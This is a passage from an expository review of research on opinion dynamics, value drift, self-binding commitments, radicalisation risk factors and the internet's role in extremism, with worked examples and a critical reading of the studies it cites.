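| E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| F | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

When ε is 0.25, A, B and C listen only to one another and all move to 0.1. The other three move to 0.9. The camps are now 0.8 apart, so neither listens to the other and their views stop changing.

With ε at 0.65, only C and D can hear anyone on the other side at first. C averages 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 and moves to 0.275, while D moves to 0.725. Each is now within 0.65 of everyone on the other side, and two steps later all six are at 0.5. Agreement depends on these two moderates, who start 0.6 apart, so the group would stay split if ε were even slightly below 0.6.

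The narrow case also shows how people can diverge even when attraction is the only force. C and D move from 0.6 to 0.8 apart because each is drawn towards more extreme neighbours. The standard deviation of the whole group falls slightly, from 0.41 to 0.40, so someone looking only at the overall spread would miss this divergence.

The same thing can happen to two people who start almost in agreement. Suppose Lena starts at 0.45 and Jonas at 0.55, alongside eight people at 0.25 and eight at 0.75, with ε again at 0.25. Lena can hear Jonas and the first eight, but not the second eight, who are 0.30 away. Jonas can hear Lena and the second eight, but not the first. After one step Lena is at 0.30 and Jonas at 0.70, and they can no longer hear each other. They end up at about 0.28 and 0.72, more than four times as far apart as they began, because the initial difference of 0.1 decided which group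 each of them listened to. Outside the model, people can also choose their group, as the Bennington women did when they settled in liberal communities, and this would tend to widen the gap.

### Do opposing views repel people?

If people only average their opinions with those of others, no one can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. Some models therefore add repulsion, so that people move away from views they strongly dislike. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, Araújo (2026) simulates 200 people with opinions from −1 to 1, who meet their neighbours and also see one another's views online. People are attracted to online opinions less than 0.3 from their own, unaffected by those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and repelled by those further away, more strongly as the distance grows.

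Adding repulsion reverses the effect of contact. A feed that ignores people's opinions brings scattered groups together when there is no repulsion, but drives almost everyone to one end of the scale or the other when there is. With repulsion, a feed that favours similar views separates people most slowly, because it hides their opponents. The average distance from the centre at the end of these simulations was about 1.00 with the feed that ignores opinions and 0.79 with the feed that favours similar views.

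Models like these can show that a rule would be enough to produce a pattern, but not that real people follow the rule. Araújo chose the distances instead of estimating them from data, and calls repulsion a contested mechanism. The six-person example is only arithmetic.

The best-known evidence for repulsion is a field experiment that Christopher Bail and colleagues published in 2018 as *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter often, and paid a random selection of them to spend a month following an automated account that shared messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been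 due to chance.

The experiment shows that contact with opposing views can backfire, but not that distance was the reason. A month of messages from prominent opponents may annoy people, or remind them which side they are on, as a friend's opinion would not. Araújo notes that other field experiments on exposure have reduced polarisation or left it unchanged. Some analyses of how friendships and opinions develop together support repulsion, while controlled laboratory experiments have found little sign of it.

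There is weak evidence of this in the classroom too. Baum and colleagues found that Democratic instructors in the humanities and social sciences made students about 0.6 percentage points more likely to become Republicans, mainly those who had arrived conservative. But the result changed when the team included a different set of students. Living with a political opponent appears to have the opposite effect, if any. Most students who changed their politics while sharing a room with someone who disagreed moved towards their roommate's views, and at Sciences Po, friendships between political opposites did not measurably push them further apart.

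## Do changed circumstances change people's values, and can people guard against it?

Events can change people, just as friends can. Lena and Jonas might both live through a recession, or Jonas might lose his job while Lena keeps hers. Economists find that shocks to whole societies affect people's outlook for decades. But sociologists and psychologists find that personal events, such as marriage or unemployment, barely affect people's politics.

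### Growing up in a recession

*Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2025) reviews research on recessions, inflation, wars, migration, terrorist attacks, pandemics and natural disasters. It concludes that such shocks affect people's politics, their willingness to take risks and their trust in institutions. Economic shocks generally move people to the right, while the effects of other shocks depend on the context. The effects are strongest and last longest in people who were young adults at the time.

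It is hard to show that a recession caused any of this, because people who were young during a recession also shared the same wars, films and political leaders. Researchers therefore compare people of similar age who grew up in different regions, since a recession hits some regions harder than others. Carreri and Teso did this for members of the US Congress born after 1911. Giuliano and Spilimbergo report their finding that members who had experienced a recession in early adulthood, in the state where they grew up, were about 0.15 standard deviations more conservative on redistribution than others in the same Congress. The gap was about as large within each party, so it couldn't be explained just by recessions leading future politicians to join the Republican Party. There was no gap on policies unrelated to redistribution.

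Bietenbeck and colleagues came closer to measuring values, using a survey of about 65,000 people in 75 countries that asked about trust, altruism and how people respond to kind and unkind treatment. People who had experienced a recession when young scored lower on a combined measure of these, by about as much as men score below women. But neither trust nor altruism alone showed a significant effect. The clearest drop was in people's willingness to return a favour, which is quite different from Schwartz's benevolence.

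Some of the effects are also smaller than they sound. Cotofan and colleagues found that a fall of one log point in regional income during a person's youth, which is a 63% loss, raised anti-immigrant feeling by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. By that estimate, a more ordinary fall of 10% would raise it by about 0.04 points.

How open people are to changing their values may depend on their age. One hypothesis is that people form their values mainly between about 18 and 25, the "impressionable years", and change little afterwards. Another is that people gradually become less open to change throughout life, and a third is that they stay open throughout. Economists also suggest that people learn more from what they have lived through than from what they have read. A bad year may therefore affect younger people more, because it is a twentieth of a 20-year-old's experience but only a sixtieth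 of a 60-year-old's.

A study of Israeli kibbutzim (collective farms) helps to decide between these. Abramitzky and colleagues found that members of the kibbutzim hit hardest by a financial crisis around 1990 moved to the right in national elections. The shift was at first about equal across age groups, but it lasted only among the young. Older members thus behaved as if they had the settled dispositions described in the panel studies, while younger members behaved as if they were updating.

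The direction of the effect is less certain than the importance of age. In 2014 Giuliano and Spilimbergo reported that recessions move young people to the left. Their paper was later retracted because the results could not be replicated, and their new analysis, which covers more years and countries, finds a move to the right. Both versions found that the impressionable years matter most. Several other studies in the review use a similar design and may share its weaknesses.

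Some of the changes may also be in beliefs rather than values. Malmendier and Nagel found that Americans who had lived through high stock returns were more likely to own stocks. The likelihood differed by about 10 percentage points between people near the top and near the bottom of the range of experienced returns. But experience of stock returns didn't predict who bought bonds, and experience of bond returns didn't predict who bought stocks. A person who had become more cautious in general would avoid both. These investors seem to have changed their beliefs about one kind of investment.

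### Why divorce and unemployment seem to matter less

*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) tests whether events in a person's own life can have effects like those of a recession. It uses four long-running household surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It covers 40 measures of political views and six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. For each event, it compares the change in views among people who went through it with the change among similar people who had not, or had not yet.

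The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 240 combinations of event and question, 43 showed a statistically significant effect, when chance alone would produce about 12. So the events have some effect, but only seven estimates were above 0.05. The main exception was a first job. People who started work became less trusting, and their views on immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction.

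Some people's views did change. A third of the individual trends moved by more than 0.25, and nearly a tenth by more than 0.5. Some of this is noise, because the typical person had answered only about six times, but the six events explained little of the movement. Haehner and colleagues (2025) also found weak effects of personal events in seven panel surveys, and the psychologist Mark Brandt found similarly weak effects on 84 attitudes during the Covid pandemic.

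The two sets of findings are compatible, partly because the effects of shocks are also small. If the answers to a question have a standard deviation of 0.25, Keskintürk's median effect is about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the members of Congress. But a recession pushes a large part of a generation the same way, and a shift of 0.15 standard deviations turns an even split into roughly 56 to 44, which is enough to decide many elections. If half the population had experienced such a shock, it would still account for less than 1% of the variation between people.

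Personal events may also push people in different directions. If one person who loses a job blames employers and another blames immigrants, the average effect is close to zero even though both have changed. A recession may have a more uniform effect because it also changes what newspapers report, what parties promise and what friends talk about. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. Some studies of shocks also measure votes, which can change while values stay the same. Funke and colleagues, whose research Giuliano and Spilimbergo review, found that far-right parties' vote shares rose by about 30% in the five years after a financial crisis.

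Age probably explains part of the difference, since a first job, the one personal event with a clear effect, usually comes early in life. But it can't explain all of it, because Keskintürk found that the general result did not depend on people's age at the time of an event.

A shared shock is therefore more likely to separate generations than friends. If Lena and Jonas are the same age and come from the same town, a recession should move their values in roughly the same direction, which could set them both apart from their parents.

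### People who meant to stay the same

Most people in these surveys had probably never tried to keep their views from changing. Effective altruists often try to, because many plan to give for decades. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) looked at what had become of 38 people he had met about five years earlier, during his first year in the movement. He included only people who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by pledging to give or working for one of the movement's organisations. He also had to know them well enough to say what had happened to them.

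Savoie sorted them by how large a part effective altruism played in their lives. He put 16 in a "50%" group, who gave about half their income or organised most of their lives around the movement, and 22 in a "10%" group, for whom it was one priority among several. Five years later, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at their original level. The other 21, or 55% of the total, had drifted. Nobody had moved up from the 10% group to the 50% group. He would have missed a small drop, such as from 50% to 40%.

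When readers asked, Savoie estimated that about three-quarters of those who left the 50% group had moved to the 10% group, which would mean that only about 2 of the 16 had given up entirely. His sample of 38 people was so small that the true rate of drift could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, even if he had picked them at random. But they were his acquaintances, and he suspected that this made the rate look too low, because he tended to lose touch with people who left. On the other hand, a reader who looked up the 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's team in 2011 judged that about 75% were still highly dedicated more than six years later.

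Savoie talked to many of those who had drifted, and most had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. He found no single cause, but many had left university, moved, married or had children. To show how drift can happen, he combined several real cases into a fictional student called Alice. Alice neglects her university group during a hard year, falls in love with a man who doesn't share her interest in charity, and takes a consulting job that his family approves of. She means to donate once she has settled in, then once she has some savings, and ends up giving a little over 1% of her income. Each decision is reasonable, but the result would disappoint her younger self.

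Fifteen of Jurczyk's eighteen interviewees said they had not drifted significantly, and most thought they were unlikely to. But Jurczyk found nearly all of them through the movement's Facebook groups, which include few people who have left the movement. Fifteen of the eighteen mentioned losing contact with the community as a reason they or others might leave, and ten mentioned starting a family.

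More recent figures come from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give 10% of their income to effective charities. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fits a curve to the percentage of pledgers who record any donation t years after pledging:

P(t) = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52ᵗ

This gives 59% in the first year, 44% in the second, 36% in the third and 29% after five years. The decline then almost stops. People who keep recording donations give about as much as before, an average of roughly $8,500 a year.

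Some pledgers give without recording it, but probably not many. When Giving What We Can surveyed people with no recorded donations for 2023, 28 of the 48 who replied said they had given after all. However, only about a tenth had replied. The team then followed up 50 of those who hadn't. Six answered with a figure, and all six had given nothing to highly effective charities. Two more said they had donated but gave no amount. From this thin evidence, Whitfield estimates that about 5% of the non-recorders had given, which would mean that about 40% of all pledgers gave that year. (A later sentence mistakenly describes the 40% as those who did not.)

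These figures also reflect more than drift. Four in ten pledgers recorded no donations even in their first year, so many of them may never have started giving.

### Did their values change, or their lives?

Toon Alfrink argues in *Against value drift* (2019) that what usually changes is people's incentives, not their values. On this view, Alice gave to charity while her friends admired giving, and stopped when she joined a circle that admired other things. If she always cared more about approval than about charity, her values never changed. Jurczyk replies that incentives work only because people already value something, such as belonging. That is true, but it doesn't show whether Alice's priorities changed order or only came into conflict for the first time.

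Other people can easily mistake a change in someone's circumstances for a change in their values. A reader of Savoie's figures wrote that after she had a baby, other effective altruists assumed she no longer cared about having an impact, though nobody assumed this of the child's father. She worried that the assumption would come true because people would stop telling her about opportunities in the movement, which often spread by word of mouth.

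Most people who answered Whitfield's follow-up survey said that they lacked income or intended to give later, which fits a change in circumstances. But people who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer, and Alice also told herself "later".

None of these counts measured people's values, so better studies would start there. Researchers could give a questionnaire like Schwartz's to the same people every year or two, including after they left the movement. If someone who had stopped giving still ranked universalism as high as before, changed circumstances would be the more likely reason they stopped. It would also help to ask people where a stranger's $1,000 should go, since a new parent who can't spare that much can still make the choice.

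A third test, the one suggested for Lena's flight, is to restore the old circumstances. One of Jurczyk's interviewees moved away from a city with many effective altruists, lost interest, and regained it after moving back. This looks like a change of circumstances rather than of values, though the friends in the city may have changed the person's values back. Restoring a person's old income would therefore be a cleaner test than restoring their old friends, as long as it happened before their values adapted to having less.

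### Do people see change coming?

People may commonly underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some people to fill in a questionnaire as they would have ten years earlier, and others to fill it in as they expected to ten years later. People expected to change less than people ten years older remembered changing. For example, 30-year-olds expected their values to change less by the age of 40 than 40-year-olds remembered theirs changing since 30. The same was true of personality and of tastes in things like music and food.

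One criticism is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The team checked for this with personality but not with values. They compared the personality change people remembered with the change in a survey that had measured the same adults twice, about ten years apart, and the amounts were similar.

The other criticism is statistical. Suppose Lena is sure that her concern for nature will change by two points over the next ten years, but has no idea which way. Her best forecast of her future rating is her present one, so the questionnaire would record that she expects no change, even though she expects a change of two points. Some of the illusion may therefore come from how the researchers asked the question.

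Most people can also reasonably expect their values to change little, since most adults in the long-running surveys kept much the same priorities, but they would be wrong to be certain of it. Savoie's acquaintances needed only to realise that they might be among the minority who change a lot, or that their lives might change even if their values didn't.

### Ways of holding on

Several defences proposed by effective altruists make it harder to act on new priorities. Savoie recommends automatic monthly donations, and jobs and degrees of little use outside altruistic work. For people who want to save now and choose a charity later, he suggests a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charities, though the donor can still recommend which ones. In *Concrete Ways to Reduce Risks of Value Drift and Lifestyle Drift*, Meissner (2018) also suggests living near like-minded people,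 and discounting any long-term plan by the chance of abandoning it.

The discount can be large. Suppose Lena, who is 25, plans to give $10,000 when she is 30. If her chance of doing so is 45%, the share of Savoie's acquaintances who did not drift, the plan is worth $4,500 in expectation. A dollar given at 30 would then have to do more than twice as much good as a dollar given now to justify waiting. This calculation overstates the case for giving early, because many of those who drifted still gave something. Meissner also points out that older people have more skills and knowledge to do good with.

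A donor-advised fund reliably protects the money already in it, but not money the donor has yet to earn, and it doesn't keep the donor altruistic. A pledge covers future income but is much easier to break, as the Giving What We Can figures show. Pledges may still help, since some people might have given even less without one. Whitfield reports that, by pledgers' own estimates, about a third of their donations would not have happened without Giving What We Can. But people find it hard to say what they would have done otherwise, and nobody has tested this by assigning pledges at random.

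The evidence that like-minded company guards against drift is somewhat better. The Bennington women who stayed liberal tended to have liberal husbands and friends, and Jurczyk's most involved interviewees reported little drift. In both cases, though, people who were going to stay committed anyway may have sought out such company. Like-minded company may also help only while it lasts. One of Savoie's readers had seen many people join because their friends did, then drift after their friends changed.

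Jurczyk also warns that a close community can shield its members from good arguments as well as from temptation. Most defences against value drift have this problem, because they also make it harder for people to change their values for good reasons.

### Should a present self bind a later one?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates. The nobleman is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man asking for her consent as his "corrupted later self".

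Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel bound. She made her promise to the young man, and if the middle-aged man is in some sense someone else, he can't release her from it. This follows from Parfit's view that survival matters because of psychological connections, such as shared memories, intentions and ideals, which come in degrees. A man who has lost his central ideals is less closely connected to his younger self than one who has kept them. If someone asked an AI system to hold them to a wish and later changed their mind, the system would be in much the same position as the wife.

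However, part of the example's appeal probably comes from sympathy with the peasants. Suppose instead that the young man is a proud landowner who fears that he will turn socialist, and makes his wife promise to stop him from giving the land away. The later self is just as distant from the earlier one, but far fewer people would want her to keep this promise. If so, whether she should keep it depends on which self has the better values as well as on the distance between them, and the two selves disagree about whose values are better.

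Readers had the same argument about Savoie's advice. One called commitment devices uncooperative towards one's future self, and objected to the assumption that any change must be for bad reasons. Another compared a smoker who relapses with a donor who cuts back from 50% to 10% after starting a family. The smoker usually regrets relapsing, but the donor may think their family now has a stronger moral claim on them, and even their younger self might have agreed. A third reader pointed to a harder case, in which the older self is content with a change that would have dismayed the younger self. No option is neutral here, because doing nothing leaves the decision to the later self.

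L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to trust the earlier self less. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. People usually make a decision by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would like it. Paul argues that they can't decide whether to have a first child this way, because they can't know beforehand what it will be like and their preferences may change. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to find out who they would become.

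Critics reply that people can ask those who already have children, or look at how similar people have fared. Paul answers that such evidence shows only whether parents are satisfied by the standards they acquired in becoming parents. She imagines people deciding whether to become vampires when everyone who has become one recommends it. The example doesn't establish how often real events change people this much. In Keskintürk's surveys, having a first child had little effect on political views on average, though parenthood may change a person's other priorities a great deal.

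Parfit's nobleman doesn't quite have this problem, because he already knows that his later self will want to keep the land after growing used to being rich. Self-binding is easiest to defend in cases like this, where a person can foresee the change and its cause and would reject both. It is harder to defend for someone about to have a child or study a new subject, because they may learn something their present self would want to know.

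It also matters which later changes a commitment allows. If Lena puts money into a donor-advised fund, she can't later spend it on a bigger house, but she can move it from protecting wetlands to fighting malaria if she finds better evidence. The nobleman's document could have worked similarly, with his wife consenting if he had a good argument for changing his mind, but he had made her promise to refuse whatever he said.

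## How do people become radicalised, and what does the internet add?

Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* that less than 1% of people with extremist beliefs ever commit extremist violence. If Jonas came to believe that airline staff deserved violence, he would still probably never hurt anyone. Whatever leads people to extremist beliefs can't be enough to explain the violence, because nearly everyone who holds such beliefs never commits it.

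Some models nevertheless place belief and violence on a single path. In Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism", which *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* summarises, nearly everyone stays on a ground floor of general grievance and a tiny number climb to the top. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko use two separate pyramids instead. The pyramid of opinion rises from people with no interest in a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who justify violence for it, to the few who feel a personal duty to act. The pyramid of action rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists. Everyone has a place on both, and moving up one doesn't require moving up the other. Jonas could justify violence for a cause while doing nothing for it.

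McCauley and Moskalenko argue that some people also join a violent group first, to follow a friend or lover or for excitement or status, and adopt its beliefs later, if at all. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Pathways to radicalisation*, the Australian government's Living Safe Together programme likewise holds that many people join extremist groups for social reasons.

It isn't clear how many violent extremists are only weakly committed to extremist beliefs. Wolfowicz and colleagues think extremist beliefs probably lie behind almost all extremist violence, and they found a correlation of 0.30 between extremist attitudes and violent behaviour. A correlation that modest is consistent with some violent people having weak beliefs, but it would also arise if every violent person were a firm believer and most believers were peaceful. The evidence for weakly committed offenders comes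 mainly from case histories, and an offender who says he just went along with friends may be playing down his convictions.

### Need, narrative and network

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski, with Jocelyn Bélanger and Rohan Gunaratna, tries to explain both the belief and the violence in *The Three Pillars of Radicalization* (2019). Their model combines a need, a narrative and a network. The *need* is the wish to matter and to have other people's respect, which they call the quest for significance. The *narrative* is an ideology that presents violence for a cause as a way to earn that respect. The *network* is the group of people who share the narrative, make it seem true and admire those who live by it.

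Suppose Jonas loses his job and feels worthless. A humiliation like this can trigger the need, as can discrimination against his group or a chance of glory. He could satisfy it in many harmless ways, such as retraining or coaching a football team. If he comes across the narrative, fighting for the cause becomes another way to satisfy it. If his new friends also believe in the narrative, they will respect him for agreeing and think less of him for doubting. The need may then grow so strong that his other concerns, such as his family, his safety and his old objections to violence, no longer restrain him. According to the model, violence is so rare because most people never give up those other concerns.

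Because the three parts are supposed to work together, the need alone should have little effect. Wolfowicz and colleagues found only weak correlations between the quest for significance and both extremist attitudes (0.14) and willingness to use violence (0.11). This fits the model, but we would also expect weak correlations if the need hardly mattered. A better test is whether the need matters more among people in more radical surroundings. Katarzyna Jasko, Kruglanski and colleagues tested this with surveys in Sri Lanka, Morocco and Indonesia in *Social Context Moderates the Effects of Quest for Significance on Violent Extremism* (2020), and found that the need was more strongly linked to support for violence in those surroundings.

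*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used data from 10,407 people in 40 countries to compare the earlier review's 12 strongest correlates of willingness to use violence. Many of the 12 overlap, so the researchers looked for those that still predicted willingness after accounting for the others. Three consistently did: moral justifications for violence, a passion for the cause that controls the person, and a sense that one's group is discriminated against. Among 80 jailed jihadists in Spain, the first two still predicted willingness, but the link with discrimination was weaker.

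This fits the need and the narrative fairly well, but none of the 12 factors measured who a person's friends were, so the study couldn't test the network. One of the strongest predictors is also very close to the outcome, since people who think violence is justified will be readier to say they would use it. And in most of the countries, the participants were supporters of the governing party answering questions about violence on its behalf, which is not what most people mean by extremism. A decisive test of Kruglanski's model would measure all three parts in the same people before any of them radicalised, and it would need an enormous sample because so few people radicalise.

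### Which risk factors matter

Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled 1,302 estimates from 127 studies in democratic countries. The table shows some of the correlations they found. A blank cell means they gave no estimate, and an asterisk marks an estimate that could be due to chance.

| Factor | Extremist attitudes | Willingness to use violence | Violent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.07 | −0.03* | −0.04* |
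| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06* | 0.19 |
| Quest for significance | 0.14 | 0.11 | |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Friends involved in crime or extremism | 0.17 | | 0.30 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | | 0.28 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | | 0.19 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | | 0.35 |
| Extremist attitudes | | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Previous imprisonment | | | 0.63 |

Income and education have almost no correlation with extremist attitudes, although poverty and poor schooling are popular explanations of terrorism. One study in the review found that 90% of Palestinian terrorists had full-time jobs, compared with 60% of the general population. Most of the factors with larger correlations also predict ordinary crime, such as a criminal record, low self-control and friends who are a bad influence.

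Even these factors are poor predictors of who will become violent, because violence is so rare. Suppose researchers compare 100 violent extremists with 100 peaceful people who hold the same beliefs, and find that 60 of the violent group and 30 of the peaceful group have friends involved in crime or extremism. This gives a correlation of 0.30, the same as in the table. Now take 10,000 people with extremist beliefs, of whom 100 will become violent. At the same rates, 60 of the 100 have such friends, but so do 2,970 of the other 9,900. Only about 2% of the people with such friends will become violent, compared with 1% of the whole group.

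The highest correlation in the table, 0.63, would arise if 65 of the violent group and 5 of the peaceful group had been in prison. The 10,000 would then include 560 former prisoners, of whom only 65 would become violent, so treating them all as future attackers would be wrong about seven times out of eight. The error rate would be far higher in the general population, where violent extremists are much rarer.

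It is also unclear how many of these factors are causes. In 186 of the review's 206 samples, researchers measured everything at a single time, so they couldn't tell, for example, whether people's friends had radicalised them or they had looked for radical friends. The estimates for violent behaviour also mix two comparisons. Some studies compared terrorists with the general population, while others compared them with peaceful extremists, which comes closer to showing why some extremists become violent.

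### Support for violence falls as well as rises

Surveys that question the same people more than once show that extremist attitudes can also weaken. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and change in support for political violence*, scored Americans on 35 measures of their views on political violence in 2022 and 2023. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, which ran the survey, report that support fell for 19.9% of the 9,385 respondents, rose for 14.2% and did not change for 65.9%. Very few of these people can have been in a programme against extremism. Evaluations of such programmes therefore need a comparison group, because some participants' support would have fallen anyway.

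The team also asked about 18 events in people's lives over the year, few of which were associated with a change in support for violence. People whose finances had improved became less supportive than others, while those who had given up on politics became more supportive. Among people who in 2022 thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one political aim, none of the events made a detectable difference. These results resemble Keskintürk's finding that marriage, unemployment and other personal events barely affect people's ordinary political views.

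The one large effect was a sharp fall in support for violence among people who had strongly approved of violent extremist groups in 2022 and who reported that their political beliefs had "changed a lot". But this may describe the change rather than explain it, since someone who has turned against an extremist group would probably say their beliefs had changed a lot, whatever the reason.

The survey has only two answers per person, so it can't separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Its figures for both rises and falls therefore probably overstate how many people permanently changed their minds.

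### How one forum became more extreme

A group can change faster than most of the people in it. A Reddit forum for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, began in mid-2016 largely as a self-help group. By the time Reddit banned it in November 2017, it had come to promote hatred and violence against women. In *To the Extreme*, Shi, Kiley and DiPietro (2024) analysed almost 1.2 million posts from 39,131 accounts to see how this change had happened.

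They used software to group words that tended to appear together into 30 topics. In the first months, 51.0% of the content was about problems in daily life, such as loneliness and depression, and 15.9% was about the core incel ideology, with its own jargon for different kinds of men and women. By the end, daily life had fallen to 39.7% and the ideology had risen to 25.2%. Members also wrote "we" more often, swore more, and used fewer words that signal reasoning or doubt, such as "because" and "maybe".

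Part of the change came from a shift in who was posting. Shi and colleagues read the posts of 1,000 users, labelled most of them as incels or outsiders, and trained a model to label everyone else. At first the forum attracted similar numbers of both. The outsiders often challenged the ideology or offered advice, but their share of users shrank during 2017.

Replies on the forum also became more ideological. Early on, a post with a lot of ideology drew an average of 0.47 ideological replies, and by the end it drew 0.95. If each of those replies draws further ideological replies at the same rate, the early post leads to about 0.8 more ideological posts over three rounds (0.47 + 0.47² + 0.47³), and the late one to about 2.7. A busier forum can't be the whole explanation, because replies about daily life became less common over the same period. Shi and colleagues suggest that jargon lets members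 show they belong with very little effort. Talking about real experiences takes more thought and can start arguments, because the experiences may not fit the ideology.

Moderators may also have contributed. One strictly policed posts that challenged the forum's prevailing views. The data don't include removed posts, so some of the apparent loss of disagreement may be due to moderators deleting them.

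The study also measured posts rather than beliefs. Its figures for incels combine early members with later arrivals, so the forum could have become more extreme because moderate members left and more extreme ones joined, even if few individuals changed. Kiley's own panel studies make this somewhat more plausible, since they found that most adults' views are settled. Individual change and turnover may both have contributed, and following accounts from their first post to their last would help to separate the two.

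### Use, speed and cause

Extremists use the internet, as almost everyone does, but most of those whose cases researchers have studied did not radicalise through it alone. In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Paul Gill and colleagues examined the cases of 223 people convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom and found that those who met other extremists in person were also more likely to talk to extremists online. For many of them, then, online contact added to meetings in person instead of replacing them.

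*Exploring the Role of the Internet in Radicalisation and Offending of Convicted Extremists* (Jonathan Kenyon, Jens Binder and Christopher Baker-Beall, 2021) used professional assessments of extremists convicted in England and Wales to compare those who had radicalised mainly online, mainly in person or through both. The internet became more important over the years, but assessors judged the mainly online group to be less engaged with their cause and less capable of serious harm than the others. This may partly be because online activity leaves a trail, which may help police arrest people earlier.

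The risk-factor review suggests that what people see online, and whom they meet there, matters more than how long they spend there. Hours online had a correlation of only 0.06 with extremist attitudes, compared with 0.26 for exposure to radical media. Online contact with extremists had a correlation of 0.31 with violent behaviour, almost the same as the correlation for having friends involved in crime or extremism, though the 0.31 figure comes from just two samples. The systematic review *Is radicalization a family issue?* found more radicalisation among people with extremist family members, and less among people with a strong commitment to their family.

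People who are already drawn to extremism look for extremist material and company online, so a link between internet use and radicalisation doesn't show that the internet causes it. To test for causation, researchers need something that changes people's access to the internet for reasons unrelated to their views. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz used internet and Facebook outages in Germany. They found that attacks on refugees rose with anti-refugee feeling on Facebook, especially in places where more people used social media, and that this link weakened during outages. This is good evidence that social media can increase violence, but it doesn't show that social media gave the attackers their beliefs, because they may have been hostile to refugees long before.

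The evidence that the internet speeds up radicalisation is weaker. On 21 October 2026 Sandra Booth, an acting deputy commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, told a parliamentary inquiry that radicalising or manipulating someone online used to take months or years but now takes days in some cases. Xinhua's *AI driving acceleration of online radicalization* (2026) reports that she attributed the change to AI, growing grievance, young people's search for purpose and belonging, and more sophisticated online networks. The force's commissioner, Krissy Barrett, makes the same claim in *AFP Commissioner Statement on Funding of Counter-Terrorism Online Centre* but gives no figures. *National Press Club address by AFP Commissioner Krissy Barrett* reports that since 2020 counter-terrorism teams had investigated 48 people aged 12 to 17, and that 25 of them had faced charges, but these figures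 don't measure how long each person took to radicalise.

The police see evidence that researchers don't, so their testimony deserves some weight. But it is about "some cases", and a few people may always have radicalised quickly. Booth was speaking of both manipulation and radicalisation, and someone can manipulate a teenager into doing something harmful within days without changing the teenager's beliefs.

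To test the police claim that radicalisation now takes weeks rather than months, investigators would need to record when each person first came across extremist material or people, first supported violence, and first took a step towards it. They would need to do this in the same way for cases from many different years, including those that began offline. If the typical time between these events had shrunk from months to weeks, and not just the shortest time, that would support the claim.

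Even then, two things could make radicalisation look faster than it is. If the police now step in sooner, the time from first contact to arrest will shrink even if people radicalise no faster than before. Recent cases will also look quick because slower ones have not yet been recorded. Someone who first saw extremist material in January 2026 could appear in that October's figures only if they radicalised within ten months. Researchers could correct for this by comparing, for each year of first contact, how many people radicalised within, say, six months. They would also need to count those who saw the material and never radicalised, but police files leave out most of these people. To test Booth's point about AI, researchers would need records of who had used a chatbot or another AI tool, so that they could compare those people with similar people from the same year who had not.

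## Do social media feeds change political views, and can a redesigned feed change them back?

Before chatbots, critics blamed online radicalisation on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts or videos each user sees. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube's algorithm kept people watching by recommending more and more extreme videos. In this "rabbit hole", a viewer might start with a complaint about cancelled flights and, a few recommendations later, be watching a video that calls for attacks on airline staff. This would matter a great deal if it were common, because recommendations account for 70% of viewing on YouTube, according to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022).

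### The YouTube audits

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), an early test of whether YouTube radicalises its users, tracked people who at first commented only on videos from the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of contrarian commentators. Many later moved on to more extreme channels. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), which reviews the debate, credits the audit with showing how recommendations could lead users to extremist videos. But people can also find such videos through friends, searches or links on other sites, so the commenters' move to more extreme channels doesn't by itself show that the algorithm was responsible.

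Several later studies found little sign of a rabbit hole. Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and neutral videos over radical ones. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another audit in which recommendations led towards popular videos, and from sad or negative videos towards happier ones. However, it also describes an audit that found, especially among right-leaning users, a "filter bubble", in which people mostly see what matches their existing views.

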